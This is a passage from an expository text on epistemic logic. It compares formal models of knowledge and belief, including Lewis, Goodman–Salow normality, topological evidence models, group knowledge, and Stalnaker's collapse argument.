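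Shrinking R(w) never removes knowledge of a fixed proposition, because a proposition that is true throughout a set is true throughout every subset of it. But a sentence about the agent's own knowledge can express a different proposition after the change. Before Nils looks, "Nils does not know that the coin shows heads" is true at both worlds, and he knows it. After he looks, the sentence is true only at t, so if the coin shows heads, it is false and he no longer knows it.

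For the same reason, Nils can learn something about Vera while his own relation stays the same. Suppose neither of them has looked at the coin yet, so both relations are universal, and Nils knows that Vera does not know which side is up. Vera then looks while Nils watches her, and her relation becomes identity. Nils's relation is still universal, so he still does not know which side is up, but he now knows that Vera does.

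Information that everyone receives together can remove whole worlds instead of single arrows. In the muddy children puzzle, which Schwarz works through for three children, each child sees the others' foreheads but not her own. In each of the eight worlds, every child considers two worlds possible, one where she is muddy and one where she is clean. Their mother tells them that at least one of them is muddy, which removes the world where all are clean. She then asks whether they know if they are muddy, and all three say they do not. Their answers remove the three worlds with exactly one muddy child, leaving four, because a lone muddy child would have seen two clean foreheads and known she was muddy.

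When the mother asks again, two children say that they know. Their answer also rules out the world where all three are muddy, because no child would know yet in that world. In each of the three worlds left, exactly two children are muddy, and all three children's relations are now the identity relation. If their mother asks a third time, they will all say that they know.

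## Deriving knowledge and belief from the same evidence

Lena's evidence is the same in h and t, so the two worlds form one cell. So far we have stipulated that her beliefs nevertheless leave open only h. A theory that starts from evidence has to explain why her beliefs rule out t and determine whether her knowledge does too.

### Lewis and the possibilities we ignore

In "Elusive Knowledge" (1996), David Lewis proposes that a person knows p if their evidence eliminates every possibility where p is false, apart from those that we, the people talking about them, are properly ignoring. What counts as knowledge therefore depends partly on the conversation. People who are not considering the possibility that they are brains in vats can truly say that they know they have hands. Once someone raises that possibility, they are no longer ignoring it, and the same sentence may become false.

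Lewis uses "evidence" to mean the person's total experience, so worlds with the same evidence form cells. In *Lewis on Iterated Knowledge*, Salow considers two ways to turn the account into an evidence relation. The simpler one uses a fixed set S of worlds that the speakers are not properly ignoring. A world is then open from w if it is in both w's cell E(w) and S, so R_K(w) = E(w) ∩ S, where R_K is the relation for knowledge.

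This construction produces every KD45 frame, provided that S contains a world from each cell. (If a cell contains no world from S, the agent "knows" everything there, including contradictions.) Knowledge defined this way has the logic of belief, and factivity fails at every world outside S. For example, if we ignore t when talking about Lena, S is {h}. Then R_K(t) is {h}, so at t she "knows" that the coin shows heads, although it shows tails.

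A defender could reply that the actual world is never properly ignored, so we should call a sentence valid if it is true at every world in S. The relation is an equivalence relation within S, so this gives S5. Salow objects that the problem remains, because t could have been actual even if it is not. "Lena could have known something false" would therefore be true, which is as hard to accept as an actual case of false knowledge.

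Several philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, have taken Lewis's account to imply S5. Wesley Holliday denied this, and Salow agrees. Salow also reports, on Robert Stalnaker's word, that Lewis first expected the account to satisfy S5 but came to find negative introspection implausible while presenting early versions of his paper.

### Making the actual world count

Under Lewis's Rule of Actuality, speakers can never properly ignore the world the subject is in, even when they do ignore it. The worlds they may properly ignore therefore depend on the world at which we evaluate the subject's knowledge. In Salow's second version, S contains only the worlds that the speakers are not in fact ignoring, and we find R_K(w) in three steps.

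1. Take w itself, every world compatible with what the subject believes at w, and every world in S.
2. Add every world that resembles one of these in a respect that is salient in the conversation.
3. Keep only the worlds in w's cell.

Every world w is now open from itself, so knowledge is factive. The second step adds worlds that resemble those from the first step, but not worlds that resemble only the additions. Such worlds can exist because resemblance is not transitive.

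Salow's main example has three worlds, x, y and z. We can interpret them using a lamp that indicates "heads" in all three. In x, the lamp works and the coin shows heads. In y, the lamp is stuck, but the coin happens to show heads. In z, the lamp is stuck and the coin shows tails. World y shares its coin result with x and its stuck lamp with z, while x and z differ in both respects. The subject believes she is in x, which is also the only world the speakers have in mind.

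| World | Worlds from step 1 | R_K | Does she know "heads"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | {x} | {x, y} | yes |
| y | {x, y} | {x, y, z} | no |
| z | {x, z} | {x, y, z} | no |

Both introspection principles fail. At x she knows that the coin shows heads, but y is open from x, and at y she doesn't know it, so at x she doesn't know that she knows. At y and z she doesn't know that the coin shows heads, but x, where she does know it, is open from both, so she doesn't know that she doesn't know.

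If we remove y, only x is open at x, while both worlds are open at z. This is Hal's relation, so positive introspection holds and negative introspection fails at z. We saw earlier that Hal's relation cannot be a same-evidence relation. Here the subject has the same evidence in both worlds, but the relation is asymmetric because z counts as a relevant possibility only when it is actual.

The definition must also ensure that people believe what they know. Step 1 includes all the belief worlds, but step 3 removes any that the evidence eliminates. A subject whose beliefs conflict with her experience could therefore know p while believing not-p, a problem that Salow credits to Jonathan Ichikawa. Salow avoids it by considering only idealised subjects, who believe everything their evidence entails.

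### Why failures of negative introspection are elusive

If subjects always know what they believe, negative introspection holds at every world in S, although it is not valid on this account. Let w be in S and let u be any world open from w. Since w is in S, step 1 for w gives only the belief worlds and S. Step 1 for u gives all of these too, because the subject has the same beliefs at u. Steps 2 and 3 preserve this inclusion because w and u are in the same cell, so R_K(u) contains R_K(w). If the subject does not know p at w, then p is false somewhere in R_K(w), and therefore somewhere in R_K(u). So she does not know p at any world open from w, which means that at w she knows that she doesn't know it.

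Positive introspection has no such protection. It fails at x in the three-world model, and x is in S.

The result is surprising because we seem able to describe failures of negative introspection easily. In Salow's example, Soraya tells us that the wall in the next room is red, but we know the lighting there is unreliable. She doesn't know the colour of the wall, and apparently she doesn't know that she doesn't know it. Yet we are attending to her situation, so it should be in S.

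Salow replies that the case involves two standards for knowledge. We take the possibility of misleading lighting seriously, so by our standard nobody knows the colour of a wall without ruling that possibility out. Soraya can tell that she has not ruled it out, so she knows that she lacks knowledge by our standard. But she doesn't know that she also lacks it by her own, less demanding standard. When we say "Soraya doesn't know that she doesn't know", the second "know" could mean knowledge by her standard. Other words seem to shift in meaning in this way. "Soraya thinks that roller-coasters are fun" normally means that she thinks they are fun for her, whatever we think of them.

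This defence depends on "know" shifting inside reports of what people think or know, which is a claim about language that has little to do with evidence. If it does not shift, Soraya's case is a counterexample, unless Lewis's defenders redefine what it means to ignore a possibility.

### Belief and knowledge from normality

Lewis's account uses the subject's beliefs to define knowledge, so it cannot explain why Lena believes what she does. In *Knowledge from Probability*, Goodman and Salow (2021) derive both knowledge and belief from evidence by comparing how normal different worlds are. For Lena, a world where the lamp is right might be much more normal than one where it is wrong.

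Their models use three relations. The first is the same-evidence relation E, and since they require evidence to be true, E(w) always contains w. The other two are:

- **Belief.** R_B(w) contains each world v in E(w) unless some world in E(w) is sufficiently more normal than v.
- **Knowledge.** R_K(w) contains everything in R_B(w), together with every world in E(w) that is at least as normal as w.

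A second definition of knowledge adds the worlds in E(w) that are less normal than w but not sufficiently less normal. Goodman and Salow name the first definition after Stalnaker, who accepts positive introspection for knowledge, and the second after Williamson, who thinks knowledge requires a margin for error. They stay neutral between the two definitions.

Belief obeys KD45 on either definition of knowledge. The set R_B(w) is the same for every world in w's cell. It is never empty, because the theory does not allow an endless series of worlds, each sufficiently more normal than the one before. For each cell, the worlds compatible with the agent's beliefs therefore form a fixed, nonempty subset of that cell, as a KD45 frame requires.

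This argument depends on the evidence relation dividing the worlds into cells. In an appendix, Goodman and Salow let the evidence relation be any reflexive relation and allow comparisons of normality to vary from world to world. If the evidence relation is Hal's and no world is sufficiently more normal than any other, then R_B(w) contains every world the evidence at w leaves open. The belief relation is then also Hal's, so negative introspection fails for belief.

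### Waiting for heads

Goodman and Salow define normality using probability. In one of their examples, someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads. World n is the world where the first heads comes on flip n, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. Worlds with more probable outcomes are more normal, so world 1 is the most normal and normality decreases as n increases.

To decide when a difference in normality is sufficient, they define the typicality of a world as the total probability of all the worlds in its cell that are no more normal than it is. The typicality of world n is the probability that the first heads takes at least n flips, which is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. World w is sufficiently more normal than world v if

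1 − (typicality of v) / (typicality of w) ≥ t

where t is a threshold, here 0.99. If v comes k flips after w, the left side is 1 − 1/2ᵏ. This is about 0.984 for k = 6 and 0.992 for k = 7, so a difference of seven flips is enough. World 1 is therefore sufficiently more normal than world 8 and everything after it, and the belief worlds are 1 to 7. Before the first flip, the agent believes that the coin will land heads within seven flips. The probability of this is 127/128.

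The agent's knowledge depends on when the coin will actually land heads. Each entry in the table gives the latest flip on which the coin could first land heads, given what the agent believes or knows.

| First heads in fact | Belief | Knowledge (first definition) | Knowledge (second definition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| flip 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| flip 3 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| flip 10 | 7 | 10 | 16 |

On the second definition, positive introspection fails in world 1. The agent knows in world 1 that heads will come by flip 7, but it leaves open world 2, where it knows only that heads will come by flip 8. On both definitions, negative introspection fails in world 10. The agent falsely believes there that heads will come by flip 7, so it does not know this, but it leaves open world 1, where it would know it.

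If the first flip lands tails, the agent's evidence leaves open worlds 2, 3, 4 and so on, and its belief worlds are now 2 to 8. It therefore stops believing that heads will come by flip 7, although tails on the first flip was compatible with everything it believed. This violates many theories of belief revision, which require agents to keep all their beliefs when they learn something compatible with them. Goodman and Salow think their result is right. The flips are independent, so after one tails the agent should expect the same wait for heads as it did at the start.

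### The same evidence with different questions

In these models, beliefs also depend on a question supplied by the context, because a world's normality is the probability of the answer that is true in that world. Suppose ten people each flip a coin until it lands heads, and the threshold is 0.75. If the question is how many tails there will be in total, the agent believes there will be between 5 and 14, but leaves open that the last person to finish will need as many as 15 flips. If the question is how many flips the last person to finish will need, the agent believes the number will be between 3 and 6, but leaves open any total from 2 to 50 tails.

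Each question gives a KD45 relation with the same cells but different belief worlds. Relative to any one question, the agent believes all the consequences of its beliefs, and the conjunction of everything it believes has a probability of at least t. The theory doesn't require the agent to combine beliefs held relative to different questions. Otherwise, the agent could combine many highly probable beliefs about separate matters into one that is almost certainly false.

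Some questions make knowledge too easy. If the question is whether p is true, the agent knows p whenever p is true and its probability is at least the threshold. Suppose Lena's evidence makes heads 99.5% probable, the threshold is 0.99 and the question is which side is up. World h is sufficiently more normal than world t, so R_B is {h} at both worlds, as we stipulated. R_K is the same relation we found earlier for Hal's true belief, so at h Lena knows that the coin shows heads even though her lamp is stuck. Goodman and Salow acknowledge the general worry and suggest that perhaps no context supplies such questions, but they leave open how contexts determine the question.

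### Evidence that conflicts

The theories so far give an agent a single body of evidence at each world, and that evidence is never false. In 2011 Johan van Benthem and Eric Pacuit proposed models in which an agent has many separate pieces of evidence, some of which may be false or contradict others. *Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures* (van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit 2018) develops the logic of these models. Each piece of evidence is a nonempty set of worlds, and the set of all worlds always counts as a piece. An agent has evidence for p if at least one piece lies entirely within p. It can have evidence for p and evidence for q without having evidence for their conjunction, since the two pieces may have no world in common.

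We work out what the agent believes from "scenarios". A scenario is a collection of pieces of evidence in which any finite number of pieces have a world in common. It must also be maximal, meaning that adding any other piece would break this property. The belief worlds are those that lie in every piece of some scenario, and the agent believes p if p is true at all of these worlds.

This changes the result for Dora, who trusts two lamps, one of which is stuck on "heads". When we combined all her evidence at t, no world was left and she believed everything. Now her pieces of evidence at t are {h}, {t} and {h, t}. They form two scenarios, one with {h} and {h, t}, the other with {t} and {h, t}. Her belief worlds at t are therefore h and t, and she has no opinion about the coin. The rule has to cover every scenario. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Appendix K* uses "some" instead of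 "every", which would make her believe "heads" and also believe "tails".

At h both lamps show "heads", so her only belief world is h. Her belief relation is thus Hal's, and she violates negative introspection at t, where she has no opinion about the coin but leaves open a world where she has one. In general, the logic of belief in these models is only K, the logic of all frames. Adding two assumptions gives KD45:

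- If the agent has the same evidence at every world of the model, it also has the same beliefs at every world, so both introspection axioms hold.
- If the pieces in each scenario always have a world in common, there is always a belief world, so consistency holds.

The second assumption holds in every finite model but can fail in infinite ones. Suppose the worlds are the natural numbers, and for each n the agent has evidence that the true number is at least n. Any finite collection of these pieces of evidence is compatible, so all of them together form a single scenario. But no natural number is at least n for every n, so no world fits all the evidence in the scenario, and the agent believes a contradiction.

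### Justifications

In *Justified belief, knowledge, and the topology of evidence* (2022), Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues regard this inconsistency as a defect and change the rule for belief. They assume that the agent has the same pieces of evidence at every world in the model. The intersection of any finite number of pieces that have a world in common counts as combined evidence. An argument for p is a union of one or more of these combined sets, all of them within p. A justification for p is an argument for p that is consistent with all the combined evidence, meaning that it shares at least one world with each combined set. The agent believes p if it has a justification for p.

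These definitions correspond to standard notions in topology, which studies nearness and continuity without measuring distances. The arguments, together with the empty set, are the open sets of a topology that the evidence generates. A justification is a dense open set, meaning one that overlaps every nonempty open set.

Beliefs are now always consistent. If the agent had justifications for both p and not-p, the two would share a world, because each is also an argument and so contains some combined evidence, which the other must overlap. But no world makes both p and not-p true. Introspection holds because the agent has the same evidence, and therefore the same justifications, at every world. Baltag and colleagues prove that KD45 is sound and complete for this notion of belief. With finitely many pieces of evidence, this notion agrees with van Benthem and Pacuit's.

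In the example with natural numbers, the agent now believes that the number is at least n, for every n, but it does not believe a contradiction. No relation R can represent these beliefs using the truth rule. Any world in R(w) would have to be a number at least as large as every n, which is impossible, and if R(w) were empty, the agent would believe a contradiction. KD45 can therefore be the correct logic for an agent even when no set of belief worlds represents its beliefs.

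### Knowledge as correctly justified belief

Baltag and colleagues define knowledge so that the agent knows p if it has a justification for p that is itself true at the actual world. This is stronger than having a justified belief that happens to be true. One of their three-world models fits the crime with three suspects. Suppose the investigators have one piece of evidence that the cook did it and another that it was the cook or the butler, but the gardener actually did it.

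| Culprit | R_B | R_K |
|---|---|---|
| cook | {cook} | {cook} |
| butler | {cook} | {cook, butler} |
| gardener | {cook} | {cook, butler, gardener} |

The investigators believe that the cook did it, so they also believe that the culprit is the cook or the gardener. The gardener did it, so this second belief is true, but they do not know it because their only non-trivial evidence for it is false. If the butler had done it, their belief that it was the cook would still be false, but they would know that it was the cook or the butler, because that piece of evidence would be true.

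For Lena, whose only informative piece of evidence is {h}, the definition gives Hal's relation again. Knowledge is factive and satisfies positive but not negative introspection. Its logic is S4.2, which is S4 plus the axiom MKp → KMp. The axiom fits Lemmon and Scott's pattern with all four numbers equal to 1, so the matching frames are those where, for any two worlds open from the same world, some world is open from both. The axiom holds here because justifications always overlap. If the agent could know p at any world, it has a justification for p and therefore none for not-p. It then does not know not-p at any world, so KMp is true everywhere.

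In these models, S5 is still the logic of what Baltag and colleagues call infallible knowledge, which covers only what is true at every world compatible with the agent's information. They note that very little is known in this sense. Knowledge in the weaker sense and their notion of belief together satisfy all of Stalnaker's axioms relating knowledge and belief, which imply that anyone who believes p also believes that they know p.

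### Losing knowledge by learning the truth

Here, an agent can lose knowledge of a fixed proposition when it learns new evidence. This was impossible in the earlier models of learning, where new evidence only removed worlds from R(w). Baltag and colleagues illustrate the loss with a case from the philosopher Peter Klein. Loretta carefully and correctly works out that she owes $500 in tax. She also trusts her accountant not to make mistakes in letters. The accountant checks her return and means to write that it contains no errors, but leaves out the word "no".

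There are three worlds, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and x₁ is the actual one. She owes $500 in x₁ and x₂, and the accountant's letters are reliable in x₂ and x₃. Her calculations give her the evidence {x₁, x₂}, and her trust in the accountant gives her {x₂, x₃}. The first piece of evidence is true because it contains x₁, and it overlaps the second, so she knows that she owes $500.

The letter adds the piece {x₁, x₃}, since a reliable accountant would not have sent the letter if Loretta's calculations were right. This piece is true at x₁. Each pair of pieces now has exactly one world in common, so each of the three worlds alone forms a combined evidence set. Any justification must overlap all three sets, so it must contain every world. Loretta therefore no longer believes or knows that she owes $500. R_K(x₁) has grown from {x₁, x₂} to all three worlds.

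Klein called such evidence misleading. Baltag and colleagues define evidence as misleading if adding it produces new evidence that is false, either alone or combined with what the agent already had. Here the letter and Loretta's trust in the accountant together give {x₃}, which is false at x₁. Baltag and colleagues prove that an agent knows p exactly when it has an argument for p that it would still believe after receiving any evidence that is not misleading.

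Knowledge requires that the justification for a belief survive, not only the belief itself. The investigators' belief that the culprit is the cook or the gardener survives all evidence that is not misleading. If they found evidence that the gardener did it, they would still believe that it was one of the two, but for a different reason, because they would no longer have a justification for thinking that it was the cook.

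### What a group can know

In *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)*, Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes (2025) extend the theory to groups by pooling all the members' evidence and applying the same definitions of belief and knowledge to it. A group can then fail to believe something that every member knows.

The example is a murder trial. Charles is guilty if he killed his wife Daisy or intended to. Each of these can be true or false, which gives four possible worlds, and he is guilty in three of them. In the actual world, he both intended to kill her and did. Alice, the jury foreperson, has heard true testimony that Charles intended to kill Daisy and a false alibi for the time of the killing. Bob, the detective, has a true statement from an eyewitness to the killing and forged love letters suggesting that Charles did not intend to kill Daisy.

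Alice's two pieces of evidence are compatible, because Charles could have intended the killing without carrying it out. The testimony about his intent is therefore a true justification for believing him guilty, so she knows this. Bob knows it too, because the eyewitness's statement is true and compatible with the letters. But when they pool their evidence, the alibi and the letters together suggest that Charles is innocent. Other combinations single out each of the three remaining worlds, so a justification would again have to contain every world, and the group therefore has no opinion about whether he is guilty.

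The usual definition of what a group knows, called distributed knowledge, gives the opposite result. Under this definition, a group knows whatever is true in all the worlds that every member's knowledge leaves open. Alice's knowledge leaves open the two worlds where Charles intended the killing, and Bob's leaves open the two where Charles carried it out. Only the actual world is in both sets, so Alice and Bob have distributed knowledge of everything that happened.

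Some logicians have objected to pooling evidence because a group should know at least as much as its members. Baltag and colleagues reply that people could reach distributed knowledge only by telling each other exactly what they know. Alice believes both the testimony about intent and the alibi, but she knows only the first, and she can't tell which of the two beliefs is knowledge. If her knowledge obeyed S5, she could tell them apart and share only the first. Since it doesn't, she can at best share all her beliefs or all her evidence. The paper proves that what a group knows or believes under the new definition is what each member would know or believe after everyone shared all their evidence.

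A weaker principle does hold: if a member knows p and the whole group believes p, then the group knows p. The group also knows what each of its members believes. The paper uses these and similar axioms to give a complete and decidable logic for the knowledge and belief of individuals and of the group as a whole. Finding a complete set of axioms that also covers every smaller group of members remains an open problem.

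## Knowledge and belief in one model, and when they collapse

We describe what an agent knows and believes with two relations, R_K for knowledge and R_B for belief. Unless we link them, they can be any two relations. For example, an agent with Vera's relation for knowledge and Lena's for belief would know at t that the coin shows tails and believe that it shows heads. Logicians usually link the relations by some or all of four principles.

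| Principle | In symbols | Condition on the relations |
|---|---|---|
| The agent believes what it knows | Kp → Bp | R_K(w) contains R_B(w) |
| The agent knows what it believes | Bp → KBp | if v is in R_K(w), then R_B(w) contains R_B(v) |
| The agent knows what it does not believe | not-Bp → K not-Bp | if v is in R_K(w), then R_B(v) contains R_B(w) |
| The agent believes that it knows what it believes | Bp → BKp | if v is in R_B(w), then R_B(w) contains R_K(v) |

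We can find these conditions in the same way as for a single relation. Suppose the last principle is valid on a frame and v is in R_B(w). Let p be true at exactly the worlds in R_B(w). Then the agent believes p at w, so by the principle it also believes at w that it knows p. Kp is therefore true at v, so p is true throughout R_K(v), and R_B(w) contains R_K(v).

Together, the two middle principles mean that the agent has the same beliefs at every world compatible with its knowledge. If belief obeys KD45, we need only the positive principle, because the negative one follows from it. An agent that does not believe p believes that it does not, so by the positive principle it knows that it has this belief. In KD45, believing that one does not believe p is equivalent to not believing p, so the agent knows that it does not believe p.

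Stalnaker (2006), in *On logics of knowledge and belief*, calls the last principle "strong belief". It is about certainty, so it does not suit every use of the word "believe". Bjorndahl and Özgün (2017), in *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief*, give the example of someone who believes that Mary is in her office but is not sure. Aucher (2014), in *Principles of Knowledge, Belief and Conditional Belief*, illustrates the difference with arithmetic, following a distinction Wolfgang Lenzen drew in 1978. A person who has checked many cases of a conjecture may think it more probable than not, which is weak belief. Once she has found a proof and checked it several times, she is certain of the theorem and takes herself to know it, though she may have missed a mistake. Weak belief does not follow the truth rule, since two propositions can each be probable when their conjunction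 is not.

### The collapse

An agent knows everything it believes if it satisfies strong belief, believes what it knows, has consistent beliefs, and has negative introspection for knowledge.

1. Bp → BKp, by strong belief.
2. BKp → not B not-Kp, by consistency.
3. not B not-Kp → not K not-Kp, because the agent believes what it knows.
4. not K not-Kp → Kp, by negative introspection.

So Bp implies Kp. Since Kp also implies Bp, the two are equivalent for every p. The proof does not use factivity, but if knowledge is also factive, the agent has no false beliefs. A logic with all these principles therefore cannot represent Lena, or Fred, who was wrong about his son.

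Halpern (1996), in *Should Knowledge Entail Belief?*, traces the argument to Lenzen. Suppose Lena falsely believes at t that the coin shows heads. By strong belief, she believes that she knows it. Since it is false, she does not know it, and by negative introspection she knows that she doesn't. She therefore believes that she doesn't know it, which contradicts her belief that she does.

Even without strong belief, steps 2 to 4 show that BKp implies Kp, so nobody can falsely believe that they know something. Frans Voorbraak pointed this out. According to Aucher, the first logic to combine knowledge and belief, published by Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann in 1986, already contained the principles needed to derive this result.

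We can also prove the collapse with frames. Take any world w. By seriality, R_B(w) has a member v, and v is also in R_K(w) because R_K(w) contains R_B(w). Since R_K is Euclidean, every world in R_K(w) is in R_K(v). By strong belief, every world in R_K(v) is in R_B(w). So R_B(w) contains R_K(w), and the two sets are equal.

Van der Hoek (1993) showed in *Systems for Knowledge and Belief* that no three of the four principles are enough for the collapse. Two worlds are enough to check this. Each row of the table violates one principle and satisfies the other three, and knowledge still differs from belief.

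| Principle violated | R_K(h), R_K(t) | R_B(h), R_B(t) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong belief | {h, t}, {h, t} | {h}, {h} | the agent believes "heads" but does not believe that it knows it |
| The agent believes what it knows | {h}, {t} | {h}, {h} | at t the agent knows "tails" and believes "heads" |
| Negative introspection | {h}, {h, t} | {h}, {h} | at t the agent does not know "heads" and does not know that it doesn't |
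| Consistency | {h, t}, {h, t} | ∅, ∅ | the agent believes everything |

In every row, knowledge is factive and satisfies positive introspection, and belief satisfies both introspection axioms, so none of these properties can replace the missing principle. Few logicians would give up consistency to avoid the collapse, but each of the other three principles has been given up by someone.

### Belief as a working assumption

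The top row of the table combines universal knowledge with one-sided belief. This is the obvious model of Lena if knowledge depends on sameness of evidence. Strong belief fails because it would require R_B(h) to contain R_K(h), and t is in R_K(h) but not in R_B(h). In general, R_K links each world to every world in its cell, while R_B links it only to the belief worlds in that cell. Every linking principle except strong belief then holds.

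Halpern lists Kraus and Lehmann, Moses and Shoham, and Friedman and himself among those who give up strong belief. He says he has most sympathy with this approach because it makes situations easy to model. Moses and Shoham give it a natural interpretation, in which an agent believes p if it knows that p follows from some fixed assumption. For example, Lena believes that the coin shows heads because she assumes that the lamp is right and knows that if it is, the coin shows heads.

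An agent of this kind can always tell its knowledge from its other beliefs. If it believes p without knowing p, by negative introspection it knows, and so believes, that it does not know p. It therefore believes "p, but I don't know that p". This is a reasonable belief for someone planning a journey who assumes that the train will be on time, but it is a poor description of Fred, who would say that he knows his son does not take drugs.

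### Restricting the step from knowledge to belief

Halpern asks whether we can keep both S5 knowledge and strong belief. Step 3 of the collapse proof applies the principle "the agent believes what it knows" to the sentence not-Kp, which is about knowledge. Halpern observes that Lenzen's arguments for the principle concern only "objective" sentences, which contain neither K nor B. If knowledge is justified true belief, the principle follows for all sentences, but it is unclear what would justify a person's belief that they do not know something. Halpern therefore restricts the principle to objective sentences.

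To make this work, he changes the truth rule for belief. Let W be the set of worlds compatible with the agent's information, and let W′ be the non-empty subset of W compatible with its beliefs. Kp is true if p is true throughout W, as before. But when we evaluate a sentence inside B, we treat W′ as the set of all worlds. The agent therefore believes that its knowledge and beliefs coincide.

Halpern's example has the same structure as Lena's case, with W = {h, t} and W′ = {h}. Because t is in W, Lena does not know that the coin shows heads, and she knows that she doesn't know it. But h is the only world in W′, so she believes that she knows it. She knows "I don't know that the coin shows heads" without believing it. Strong belief and negative introspection both hold, and she still has a false belief.

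Aucher finds the restriction "a bit ad hoc at first sight". It also means we can no longer treat the logic as a set of laws that hold for every proposition. On frames, a valid sentence stays valid when we substitute any other sentence for p. In Halpern's logic, Kp → Bp is valid when p is atomic, but it fails when we replace p with "I don't know that the coin shows heads".

Voorbraak gives up the principle even for some objective sentences. His "objective knowledge" obeys S5 and applies to anything that processes information, including a thermostat. An agent can have this kind of knowledge without being aware of it, so it need not believe everything it knows. Combining Vera's knowledge with Lena's belief is then less absurd, because the agent could store the information that the coin shows tails without its beliefs being affected. In *Generalized Kripke models for epistemic logic*, Voorbraak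 (1991) also explains justified true belief in terms of objective knowledge and KD45 belief, and shows that the logic of justified true belief is S4.2, which is also the logic of knowledge in Stalnaker's system.

### Stalnaker's system

Stalnaker keeps strong belief and the principle that knowing any proposition implies believing it. He gives up negative introspection for knowledge, which many philosophers reject for independent reasons. He starts with S4 for knowledge, consistency for belief, and all four linking principles.

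Steps 1 to 3 of the collapse proof still work, and they show that Bp implies not K not-Kp, which is MKp. Step 4 is no longer available, so we cannot go on to Kp. But we can prove the converse, that MKp implies Bp. Suppose the agent does not believe p. Then it knows that it does not believe p. It also knows that if it does not believe p, it does not know p, because this follows from a law of the system. So it knows that it does not know p, and MKp is false. Schwarz sets out both halves of this proof. The result is

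Bp ↔ MKp

An agent believes p exactly when, for all it knows, it knows p (MKp). If we added negative introspection, MKp would be equivalent to Kp, and belief would collapse into knowledge again.

Under the equivalence, the consistency principle for belief, "if the agent believes p, it does not believe not-p", becomes a principle about knowledge, MKp → not MK not-p, which is the same as MKp → KMp. This is the axiom that S4.2 adds to S4. It requires R_K to be convergent, meaning that if a world leaves open two worlds, there is some world that both of them leave open. An S4 frame need not be convergent. For example, w might leave open w, u and v, while u leaves open only u and v leaves open only v. If p is true at u and false at v, then MKp and MK not-p both hold at w, so by the equivalence the agent believes both p and not-p there.

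*Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* (Klein, Roy and Gratzl 2018) shows that, conversely, S4.2 with Bp defined as MKp proves all of Stalnaker's principles, though this depends on positive introspection for knowledge. It also shows that the K-free theorems of Stalnaker's system are exactly the theorems of KD45. Both introspection axioms for belief are easy to derive, since an agent knows what it does and does not believe, and it believes whatever it knows. To show that the system proves nothing more about belief, we take any KD45 model and interpret K as true belief. All of Stalnaker's principles hold under this interpretation, so a K-free sentence that is false somewhere in the model cannot be a theorem of his system.

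On two worlds, Hal's relation for knowledge gives Lena's relation for belief. Hal knows "heads" only at h. Since h is open from both worlds, "Hal might know that the coin shows heads" is true at both, so he believes "heads" at both. He knows "tails" at neither world, so he believes it at neither, and his beliefs are exactly Lena's. In the same way, Hal's relation reversed gives Lena's reversed, while the identity and universal relations give themselves. So each of the four KD45 relations on two worlds comes from exactly one of the four reflexive relations.

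With more worlds, several knowledge relations can give the same beliefs. In any finite S4.2 frame, R_B(w) contains the worlds that are open from every world in R_K(w). For the investigators who had evidence against the cook, only the world where the cook did it is open from every world, so they believe the cook did it, whoever the culprit is. They can also have a true belief about the culprit that is not knowledge. Klein and colleagues use a frame of the same shape to show that knowledge in Stalnaker's system is more than true belief.

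The equivalence has a strong consequence for cases of doubt. Suppose someone taking a quiz has an answer in mind but cannot tell whether she knows it or is guessing. For all she knows, she knows it, so the equivalence implies that she is certain of it. To avoid being certain, she would have to know that she does not know the answer. Real people often suspend judgement without knowing that they lack knowledge.

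### Evidence in hand and evidence that could be found

Bjorndahl and Özgün argue that Stalnaker's principles seem plausible together only because "know" can mean two things. In the first sense, you know what follows from the evidence you have. Suppose you measure your height as 5 feet 10 inches, give or take an inch. This rules out your being 6 feet tall, so you know that you are shorter than that, and presumably you believe it. People should believe what they know in this sense, but they can be certain of something without being certain that they already have evidence that guarantees it. Strong belief is more plausible if it says that people who are certain of p are certain that they could find evidence for p. But knowledge in this second sense does not imply belief, since people do not believe everything they could find out.

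They therefore use an S5 operator for knowledge, a KD45 operator for belief, and an S4 operator for "the agent could come to know p". They replace strong belief with the principle that an agent who believes p believes that it could come to know p. The collapse proof then fails because its last step would need negative introspection for what the agent could come to know.

In this system, Lena can combine three of the relations on two worlds, with Nils's for knowledge, Hal's for what she could come to know, and her own for belief. She knows nothing about the coin, she believes that it shows heads, and at h she could come to know that it does. Hal's relation implies that at t she could not come to know that it shows tails, which would be false if she could open the box. This limit holds in general because of one of Bjorndahl and Özgün's further principles, that nobody believes something they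 could come to know is false. They also study weaker systems without this principle, in which belief is no longer definable from the other two operators.

### Whether belief determines knowledge

Stalnaker's system defines belief in terms of knowledge, but philosophers have more often tried the reverse. Halpern, Samet and Segev (2009), in *Defining Knowledge in Terms of Belief*, distinguish three things this could mean.

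- **Explicit definition.** The logic proves that Kp is equivalent to some sentence that does not contain K.
- **Implicit definition.** Once we fix what is true and what the agent believes at every world, the logic allows only one answer about what it knows.
- **Reduction.** We can derive all the laws of knowledge by adding a definition of K to the logic of belief, and the definition adds no new laws of belief.

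Implicit and explicit definition are equivalent in first-order logic but not in modal logic, where an explicit definition exists exactly when there is both an implicit definition and a reduction. Halpern and colleagues assume that belief obeys KD45, that the agent believes what it knows, and that it knows what its beliefs are. They do not assume strong belief. They compare S5 with S4.4, which is S4 plus a weaker form of negative introspection that applies only to truths.

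| Logic of knowledge | Implicit definition | Reduction | Explicit definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| S5 | yes | no | no |
| S4.4 | no | yes, as true belief | no |

Lena's beliefs illustrate the column on implicit definition. R_K must be reflexive and contain R_B, so both worlds are accessible from t, and at least h is accessible from h. If knowledge obeys S5, symmetry adds the arrow from h to t, making R_K universal. If it obeys only S4.4, R_K can be either universal or Hal's relation, so her beliefs do not determine what she knows. In general, a KD45 frame has exactly one S5 relation that satisfies the linking principles, namely the relation E that sorts the worlds into cells.

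Beliefs can fix S5 knowledge without giving us a definition of it. Halpern and colleagues prove this with a three-world model, which we can describe as another version of Lena's story. In world a the box is open and she sees that the coin shows heads. In b and c the box is closed and she trusts the stuck lamp, which shows "heads". The coin shows heads in b and tails in c. Her beliefs at a leave open only a, and her beliefs at b and c leave open only b. At a she knows that the coin shows heads, but at b she doesn't, because she has the same evidence at c, where the coin shows tails.

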